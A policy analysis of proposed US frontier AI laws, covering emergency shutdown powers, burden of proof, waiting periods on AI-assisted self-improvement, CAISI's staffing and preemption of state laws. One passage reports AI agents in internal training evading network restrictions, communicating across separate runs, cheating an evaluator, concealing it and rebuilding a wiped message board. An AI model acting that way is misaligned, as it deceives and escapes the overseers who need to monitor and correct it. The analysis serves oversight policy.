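The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could authorise such an order only by referring expressly to that procedure. If Congress passed both bills without adding such a reference, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order issued on those grounds as unenforceable. The simplest solution would be to move the kill-switch requirement into the FRONTIER Act and drop the second shutdown power.

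### Two kinds of mistake

Officials with the power to stop a model can mistakenly stop a safe one or allow a dangerous one. Better evidence reduces both mistakes. When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof mostly determines which mistake they risk making.

Suppose officials review 100 models. The evidence clearly shows that 60 are safe and 2 are dangerous, but it is inconclusive for the other 38, of which 35 are safe and 3 are dangerous. If developers must prove safety, officials will stop all 38, including the 35 safe ones. If officials must prove danger, they will allow all 38, including the 3 dangerous ones. The inconclusive group is probably larger for AI than for most products because a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, so who bears the burden of proof matters more for AI.

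Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the maker. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly declined to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's safety evidence was inadequate. She did not have to prove that it caused harm. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries where it was already on sale. This system can also harm patients by delaying good drugs, but that harm is less visible because a patient who dies waiting rarely learns that the drug might have helped.

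Car makers can sell a new model without prior approval, and the government must show a defect to force a recall. In 2007 and 2010, US safety officials considered formally investigating faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars and decided against it. GM, which knew more about the fault than the officials did, began its recall in 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Neither system fits every AI model, and the right burden depends partly on how long a stop would last. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss if officials allow a dangerous one, and *C* the cost of stopping a safe one. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

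*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In the example, 3 of the 38 unclear models are dangerous, so *p* is about 8 percent. Suppose the loss would be $100 billion, and further testing could settle the doubt in 45 days, at a cost of $2 billion in lost use. Stopping is worthwhile if *p* is above 2 percent, so it is worthwhile here. If the testing would take a year and cost $16 billion, *p* would have to exceed 14 percent, so the same evidence would not justify a stop.

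The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that a stop prevents the harm. Still, the formula supports the FRONTIER Act's basic design, in which a short order needs only a preliminary determination and a longer one needs full findings. It also suggests that the Act should require the Secretary, when renewing an order, to state what testing or repair remains and how long it will take, because a stop only postpones the decision if nobody learns anything during it.

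*L* is larger for open weights because a mistake is permanent. There is a good case for requiring a developer to show that a highly capable model is safe before publishing its weights, while requiring officials to prove that a model is dangerous if the developer runs it itself and can switch it off.

### Stopping training and internal use

Controls on release come too late for some dangers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. They also describe a UN scientific panel's account of events at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when agents in internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. When OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, the agents built another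 within days of the evaluations restarting. A rule about release would not have applied to any of this. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation has therefore asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

But the OpenAI case also shows the limits of a power to stop training. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. During those two months, an official with full authority to stop the work would have had no reason to use it.

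The FRONTIER Act already covers training and internal use, but only in an emergency. In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed that government be able to block risky training, and that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

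Drug law offers a workable template for the power to block training. A company that wants to start human trials sends its plan to the FDA and waits 30 days. The trials may then begin unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", which it can do if the plan exposes people to unreasonable risk. An AI developer could similarly file a plan for a large training run, describing how it would contain and monitor the model. Officials would only have to judge whether the company could do both, not predict what the finished model could do, which nobody can do well.

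The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, securing and monitoring them matters much more and humans may be more likely to lose control. A mistake in one model could also pass into the next before anyone found it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* explains that supporters of "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development, hope to use the time to improve alignment and secure biological laboratories.

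How much a wait slows a developer depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes *s* times faster with the new model than with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

because the old model can keep working in the meantime. Suppose the next model would take 240 days with the old model's help.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
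|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| 10 times | 24 days | about 37 days | 78 days | 105 days |

If AI makes development twice as fast, a 60-day wait adds a quarter to the development time, and if AI makes it ten times as fast, the same wait more than triples it. A fixed wait therefore slows development relatively little while AI is only a moderately useful researcher, and slows it most when progress would otherwise be too fast for testing to keep up. This is an advantage over a cap on training compute, which would restrict developers in the same way whether or not self-improvement had become rapid.

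Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models and delayed pretraining its next one by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Based on the table's figures, a two-week wait is useful mainly as a trial of the procedure. A company that waits alone falls behind rivals that do not, which helps explain why Anthropic's wait is shorter than the proposed 60 to 90 days.

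Critics doubt that anyone could enforce such limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with Anthropic's warning but argues that the company understates the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology. It reports that AI models now write 80 percent of Anthropic's code. At that level, almost any use of a new model inside the company could count as helping to build the next one. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a billing program and then reuse the code in a training system.

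A developer could also avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one, so that no model is "much stronger" than the one before it. Measuring each model against the last one that went through the wait would prevent this. Internal use is harder to restrict, but a rule could cover the main uses, such as running experiments, writing training code and producing training data, and embedded evaluators could check the logs. Some prohibited use would still occur, but that is tolerable if the aim is to slow development, since a few engineers breaking the rule would speed it up far less than thousands of agents working around the clock.

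Other critics question the companies' motives. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and quoted Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said the big companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so this is a better reason to test the claim than to dismiss it. A more serious objection is that a US waiting period would not bind foreign developers. A wait that was safe when US developers had a six-month lead might become politically impossible if that lead shrank to six weeks.

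### Due process and free speech

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Courts allow officials to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a mining law that let inspectors halt dangerous operations immediately but required the government to answer a mine owner's request for temporary relief within five days. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 30 days, during which a developer might lose billions of dollars in sales. A court might accept the longer period because the evidence is more complicated, but a preliminary ruling within a week would make the order much safer from challenge.

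The bill preserves lawsuits claiming that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a company could immediately challenge a single unfair order in court, for example by arguing that the Secretary was punishing it for criticism. Courts tend to read limits on constitutional claims narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

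Free-speech law is less settled. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code restrained speech in this way, but the full court withdrew the decision for rehearing, and the government then relaxed the rules. A developer might make the same argument about publishing model weights, but its case would be weaker because people can't exchange ideas by reading billions of numbers as they do by reading source code.

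A company could also claim that a model's answers are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. An order to stop a model from breaking into computers should survive in any case because it targets conduct, but an order to stop it from explaining published biology would be more vulnerable. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by excluding publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a court treated an order as a restraint on speech, the bar on early review would be the hardest part to defend, because the Supreme Court has long required a quick judicial decision in such cases.

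### Political misuse

A government that can take a company's main product offline can use that power to threaten the company. This concern has some basis in the events of 2026. According to *What's Happening Now*, the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could still offer its models to the public, but officials had used a security measure against a developer during a policy dispute.

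The June export controls are weaker evidence of misuse, because officials had a specific technical reason for them and lifted them within weeks. But the government had recently been in open conflict with the company it targeted, and the law it used required little public explanation, so even a justified order would look suspicious.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure is meant to prevent improvised orders, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. But this protection covers only actions based wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals, it could probably still use export controls as it did in June. Ruling that out completely would be unwise, since the government needs export controls for other purposes, but Congress could require the same hearing whenever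 an export control makes a model unavailable to Americans.

Publishing provisional orders would help too. The bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, with redactions, so the public might not learn the official reasons for a 45-day shutdown under a provisional order. Anthropic's framework would also require the agency to hold models with equivalent abilities to the same standards. The bill's emergency section has no such rule. With one, a company could challenge in court an order that stopped its model but left a rival's equally capable model alone.

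An administration could also misuse the power to stop a model by not using it. Only the Secretary can issue an order, and the bill does not require the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning or explain a refusal. An administration could therefore protect a favoured company by ignoring the referral, and because the procedure is exclusive, no other agency could step in on the same grounds. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but may overrule that official. If the law required the Under Secretary to give a written opinion on every referral and send it to Congress, lawmakers would at least know when a political appointee had stopped or allowed a model against the advice of the department's AI specialists.

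## Which agency should be in charge, and what would it need?

The department has few AI specialists to give that advice. Some of the best specialists work at CAISI, its testing centre, which has no statutory basis, little money and, since July 2026, no permanent director. The main proposals would either build up CAISI or create a new office alongside it. Either office would need staff, legal powers and time before it could do what the bills would require.

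### CAISI and its counterparts

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The UK AI Security Institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the UK institute's, but counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

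According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Only some of them supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI and helps to fund research. It has had the power to demand access to a model only since August 2026, so it has not had time to build a record of testing.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders can judge few of them. Transformer points out that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is only rough evidence of which institute tests better, since CAISI may have found flaws that are classified or that the companies left out.

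CAISI's results have also had little influence. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline. Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the evaluations hardly affected it.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has since also served as acting director.

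In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported order. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that the reported order came soon after Executive Order 14409, which gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

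Supporters of closer ties to the White House told the Associated Press that such ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since testers are of little use if nobody consults them. But critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry, and outsiders can't check for that while the centre publishes nothing.

### Money, people, computers and access

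The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that even a minimal CAISI needs $26 million a year, which would pay for basic evaluations and baseline standards. Representative Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has not opposed more funding in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

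Congress has been slower to provide the money. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year, $6 million less than IFP's minimum. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted more, but a House procedural rule capped the figure. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

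Pay is probably the hardest limit to remove. Most federal salaries stop just under $200,000, while a leading developer may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. The committee's bill would let the centre hire up to 15 experts at salaries up to the vice president's, about $290,000. Paying all 15 the maximum would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than a fifth of the authorised budget. Those salaries might attract people who already want to work in government, but they wouldn't match the companies' offers.

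Some of these experts would also need security clearances to run tests involving weapons or intelligence. The most sensitive clearances can take many months and generally go only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. An agency could hire people for unclassified work while they wait, but it would need enough cleared staff from the start to handle an emergency.

Testing uses a lot of computing power as well. Suppose that one long run by an AI agent costs $500, and that testers want 100 runs on each of 20 tasks because they can learn little from a handful of failures. Testing one model would cost $1 million, and testing ten would take half of a $20 million budget. Developers could supply the computing power for free, but the agency would then depend on them for how much testing it could do.

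The committee's bill would leave access voluntary. If a company gave the centre information, no government could use it to regulate a related activity of that company. This would encourage companies to share, but if Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer might argue that the Commerce Department could not base an emergency order on what the developer had shown the department's own testers. Congress should exempt evidence of serious danger from that protection.

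### Possible homes for the regulator

The table compares the main candidates.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to secrets | Existing powers | Conflict of mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | CAISI's testers and NIST's measurement scientists | Limited | Export controls | Promotes American business |
| Energy Department | National laboratories with supercomputers | Strong, especially on nuclear weapons | Few over AI developers | Works with AI companies on supercomputing |
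| Homeland Security | CISA's cyber defenders | Moderate | Can issue some cybersecurity rules | AI would compete with border security and disaster relief |
| Intelligence agencies | NSA's hackers and codebreakers | Strongest | NSA decides which models qualify for review under Executive Order 14409 | Also exploit software flaws for spying |
| New commission | None at first | None at first | None until Congress grants them | None built in |

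Supporters of putting Commerce in charge emphasise NIST's reputation. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, a 2026 funding request from members of the House, calls NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and argues that the agency's skill in measurement suits it to lead on AI. But NIST has little experience of giving orders to companies, and some of its standards work depends on their goodwill.

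The U.S. Department of Commerce as a whole exists to promote economic growth. When the department renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". A Secretary with that mission might hesitate to suspend a leading American exporter's product.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until critics persuaded Congress that it could not do both well. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers, in early talks, have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to a department such as Energy, State or War for a similar reason. Energy would be the best place to test whether a model can help with a nuclear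 weapon, but it too has an interest in AI's success.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, already receives reports of cyber incidents and works with utilities and hospitals. It would help a regulator warn them about a dangerous model, but its expertise covers only part of what an AI regulator would oversee. CISA has also struggled to finish its incident-reporting rule.

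The intelligence agencies know the most about foreign attackers, and they have gained influence over AI policy. In October President Trump announced a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI work. But a regulator has to publish rules and defend them in court, which secret agencies do badly. The NSA would also be judging hacking abilities that it could use itself. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until thieves leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw and other attackers used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

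A separate bureau in Commerce is probably the best first home, mainly because CAISI's staff and agreements are already there. A commission would be free of these conflicts, but it would need years to build what CAISI has. The bureau could regulate while CAISI stayed in NIST and did the testing, with the Energy Department's laboratories handling classified weapons tests. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

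### How the agency would get and use authority

A federal agency can give orders to a company only if a statute allows it. CAISI has no such statute, and the House Science Committee's bill says expressly that it would grant no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would give these powers to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Statutes usually leave details to agencies, which write rules through a process called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them and publishes a final rule with its reasons. A company that objects can then sue. Judges will strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem or gave no sensible explanation, though they tend to be cautious about overruling its technical judgments.

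Courts are much less cautious about overruling an agency on the meaning of the law. For forty years, they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to the agency's view, and they must respect a statute that leaves a particular choice to the agency.

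The wording of the FRONTIER Act therefore matters. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would probably uphold any reasonable criteria. But it does not define "loss of control" or clearly authorise the Under Secretary to do so. If the agency decided that Anthropic's misconfigured tests counted as a loss of control, a judge would not have to defer to that reading and could reject it. This is another reason for Congress to define the term itself.

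The agency would also rely on others to enforce the reporting and verification rules. Under the bill, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to sue to collect penalties. That is slower than letting the agency fine companies itself, and the Justice Department could let a violation go unpunished, but it avoids a constitutional dispute. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines for fraud, the accused have a right to a jury trial.

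### How far a president can control it

Congress used to let presidents remove some regulators only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably extends to other commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or sue companies. An AI commission with real powers would almost certainly do at least one of these.

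On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission has no such tradition, so the president could probably remove its members at will, just like an under secretary. That removes much of the old argument for a commission.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit a president's influence. Congress could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or votes from both parties. These rules make it harder for an administration to misuse a commission, but they can also stop it from acting, which is a serious defect in a body with emergency powers. If a president dismissed two members of a five-member commission that needed four votes, the remaining three could not respond even to an obvious danger.

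A better option may be to protect the testers. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A centre that only measures models and leaves the orders to someone else is much less clearly exercising that power. *Slaughter* also left open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Congress could therefore try to give CAISI's director a fixed term and allow removal only for cause. The courts might still reject this protection, so the law should also require the centre to publish its methods and findings.

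The July FRONTIER Act contains none of these protections. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and could presumably dismiss that official at any time.

### An office created in a definition

One criticism of the July bill is that it barely creates the office that would carry it out. In the text that Trahan's office published, the Under Secretary for AI Security first appears in the definitions, in a clause that only identifies the official and who appoints them. The bill authorises no budget or special salaries and sets no qualifications for the post. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the company register, so licensing verifiers and reading incident reports would need other funding.

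The June discussion draft gave the work to CAISI, a much better equipped body. The draft would have formally established CAISI within Commerce under a director, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, and Transformer reports that it authorised $100 million. The July bill doesn't use CAISI, so the Under Secretary might have to recruit a second team of specialists from the same small pool.

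Trahan's November revision addresses part of this criticism by creating an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head. Confirmation lets senators question a nominee about ties to the industry and gives the head more standing in disputes with other officials. But it can also leave a post empty for months, so any final bill should name an acting head and let the office borrow CAISI's staff until the Senate votes.

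The July bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to complete three sets of rules. These rules would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create the licensing system for verifiers, and define which changes to models and frameworks are significant. In the same period, the office would have to build secure channels for incident reports and for summaries of internal risk.

A 180-day deadline leaves very little time. A typical public comment period is 60 days. The White House office that reviews significant rules may take up to 90 days to review a proposal and another 90 to review the final version, so these steps alone could take 240 days. With a 30-day comment period and two 15-day reviews, they would take 60 days. The office writing the rules would then have 120 days to hire experts, write three proposals and answer comments from some of the best-funded companies in the world.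 Congress could make this easier by allowing temporary rules that take effect at once, with public comment afterwards.

### Duties that start before the agency is ready

The table shows when the main parts of the July bill would begin.

| Time after enactment | What begins |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Transparency reports on new models; the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders |
| 180 days | The three sets of rules and the reporting channels are due |
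| One year | Large developers must have published frameworks, hired auditors and registered |
| One year after the first available verifier gets a licence | Very large developers must hire a verifier |

Several of these dates are poorly coordinated. Transparency reports would have to cover substantially modified models for up to 180 days before anyone had to define "substantial modification." If a model escaped in the second month, the developer might have no official channel for reporting it. The deadlines for hiring an auditor and publishing a framework are the same, so an auditor hired that day might have no record of compliance to examine.

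Late rules would make this worse, because the one-year deadline would not move. A company would have about six months to revise its framework if the minimum requirements arrived on day 180, but only five weeks if they arrived on day 330.

Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary must include a technical assessment with a formal finding of danger only if the department has already published relevant methods. The Secretary could skip the assessment if there were no published methods, so the department has a reason to delay publishing them. Congress should set a deadline for publication and require a written assessment in the meantime, even a short one.

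Other designs phase in their duties differently. The EU did not enforce its rules for the first year, which gave officials time to hire but let companies break the rules with little risk. OpenAI's plan would delay compulsory testing until CAISI has enough capacity. This would avoid a backlog, but Congress could postpone testing indefinitely by underfunding the centre. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department only 90 days to set up a testing programme.

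A fixed sequence with a fallback would probably work better. Incident reporting needs little expert judgment, so it could start within 90 days, through an existing secure system if necessary. Frameworks could follow soon after, since California already requires the largest developers to publish them. Verification could begin when enough verifiers had licences or after two years, whichever came first. If no verifiers were ready by then, CAISI and the national laboratories could do a shorter assessment.

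### Checks on the agency

Congress would receive several reports under the July bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists one every six months on the use of emergency orders. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent of the industry. Its first report would be due after one year, when there might be no licensed verifiers to study. These reports might not cover a danger the agency had noticed and ignored. A yearly list of serious warnings, with the agency's response to each, would be more useful, even if parts were classified.

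The Commerce Department's inspector general, who can investigate waste and misconduct in the department, could examine an office there without any new law. A new commission would need its own inspector general or an arrangement to use another agency's. This protection has been weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

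Staff movement between the agency and the companies it oversees is harder to address. Federal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest and limits former officials' lobbying of their old agency. It does not generally stop an official from taking a job at a company the agency oversees. The FRONTIER Act has conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers but none specifically for the Under Secretary.

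The agency should be allowed to hire from the AI industry, because people who work there are often the ones who understand frontier models. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had previously led alignment work at OpenAI. To limit conflicts of interest, Congress could require new officials to sell their shares in AI developers and stay out of decisions about recent employers. It could also make senior officials wait a year or two before joining a company they had regulated. A longer wait would prevent more conflicts but would put off some good candidates.

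An expiry date is meant to make Congress decide whether an agency is worth keeping. The House Science Committee's bill would end CAISI's legal basis after five years, and the Hawley-Blumenthal programme would end after seven. But Congress can also let a useful law lapse without deciding to. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. Skilled staff may also leave as an expiry date approaches. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress authorise CAISI, partly to protect its mission from political turnover. An authorisation that expired after five years would provide that protection only briefly.

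It would be safer to make the agency permanent and put expiry dates on the parts of the regime most likely to become outdated, such as the compute threshold and the testing methods. The agency would have to justify and renew them every few years, with public comment. The old versions should stay in force until the new ones are ready.

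## Should national rules replace state rules?

While a new federal office hired staff and wrote its rules, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would remain the main binding American rules for frontier developers. Congress has to decide whether a federal law should displace these state laws, which is called preemption. The Constitution allows this because it makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

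### Ceilings and floors

A federal law can act as a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or as a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states add to it. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, Illinois could shorten its own deadline to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

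A ceiling can cover a single duty, such as incident reporting, or nearly everything states do about AI. Even if Congress says nothing about state law, courts will set aside a state rule when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants any federal law to rule out implied preemption. It also wants Congress to make clear that complying with the federal rules does not protect a company from lawsuits.

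### Do the state laws conflict?

Supporters of national rules that states cannot exceed usually argue first that differing state laws impose conflicting duties. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act's uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. For frontier models, the patchwork so far consists of the three state laws covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

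The California, New York and Illinois laws don't appear to conflict, in the sense of one requiring what another forbids. The Future of Privacy Forum found that they differ mainly in reporting deadlines, audits, penalties and company filings. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, but the other two laws don't prevent a company from hiring an auditor. New York and Illinois each require a registration form, which adds paperwork but doesn't create a conflict.

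The main drawback of separate state rules is duplication. A developer may have to report the same incident to three states, and if it hid the incident, it could owe a first penalty of up to $1 million in each. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the paperwork is a minor expense. States could also reduce the duplication themselves. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under a federal law at least as strict as California's, and other states could do the same.

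State rules could still conflict later. New York's new office can add reporting requirements, and one state might order developers to publish test results that another treats as a security secret. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same four measures, including a safety framework, recurring in American and foreign legislation, so the rules seem to be converging for now.

### Better arguments for a national rule

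A more persuasive argument is that one state can make rules for the whole country. Developers usually release the same model nationwide, so if one state required a change in how they train models, people in the other 49 would get the changed model without having had a vote on the requirement. Current state laws have little effect on other states because they mostly require companies to publish and report information, but a state licensing law would have a large one. California has accepted the same logic within its own borders, since SB 53 bars its cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

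Expertise also favours the federal government in some areas. The White House (2026) argued in its legislative framework of March 20 that states should not regulate AI development because it is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. This is a good reason to put federal officials in charge of the weapons tests and emergency orders, which may depend on classified information. It is also a reason to limit how many offices receive details of an unfixed security flaw. But it does not explain why California should be barred from requiring a company to publish a safety framework, which state officials can read without a security clearance.

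### The case for keeping state laws

States have acted much faster than Congress. All three states enacted their frontier laws in less than a year, and Congress passed no comparable law in that time.

States can also try out an idea before the whole country depends on it. CSIS observes that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. It says these laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress. Illinois's audits, for example, could show whether auditors can get the access they need, but not if a national ceiling ended the audits before they began.

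The most serious danger is that a weak federal law replaces a stronger state one, as happened with junk email. In 2003 California passed a law requiring marketers to get people's consent before emailing them advertisements, starting on January 1, 2004. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let marketers email anyone who had not opted out and overrode most of California's law before the state could enforce it. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned against similarly replacing stronger state AI laws with a weaker federal one. They asked for strong federal minimum standards that states would be free to exceed.

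### From a moratorium to a floor

In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, which negotiators briefly cut to five years. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget package. President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

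None of this repealed a state law. A president can direct federal lawsuits and attach some conditions to grants, but only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can preempt state law. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its claim is right about presidents but too broad about agencies, because a valid federal regulation can override state law.

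The order also called for a legislative proposal, which became the March framework. The framework would leave states their zoning laws, their rules on government use of AI, and general laws against fraud and harm to children. But it would stop them from regulating AI development or penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model. It also recommended that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. These recommendations would have ended state oversight of frontier development and put very little in its place. The framework predates Mythos and the administration's change of position.

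The Great American AI Act draft offered more in exchange. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while creating similar federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could preempt all three frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" them, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. California could have sued under the federal rules but could not have strengthened them.

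The draft's line between development and use was also hard to draw. A state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis suggests that a court might treat a state rule as regulating development if it required safeguards that a developer could add only by retraining the model.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed its preemption clause, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill.

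### The July clause and the word "new"

The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, child protection laws and rules on their own purchases. The clause is narrower than the one in June, but it has no expiry date.

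The clause's effect on SB 53 depends heavily on the word "new". *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reads the clause as a bar on new state laws, which would leave SB 53 alone. But Rep. Lori Trahan's section-by-section summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. "New" could also mean any duty not already in the federal law, in which case California could keep the parts of SB 53 that match it. A developer that California sued would argue for the broadest reading, and the case could take years. Congress could avoid this by naming the state provisions it wants to end.

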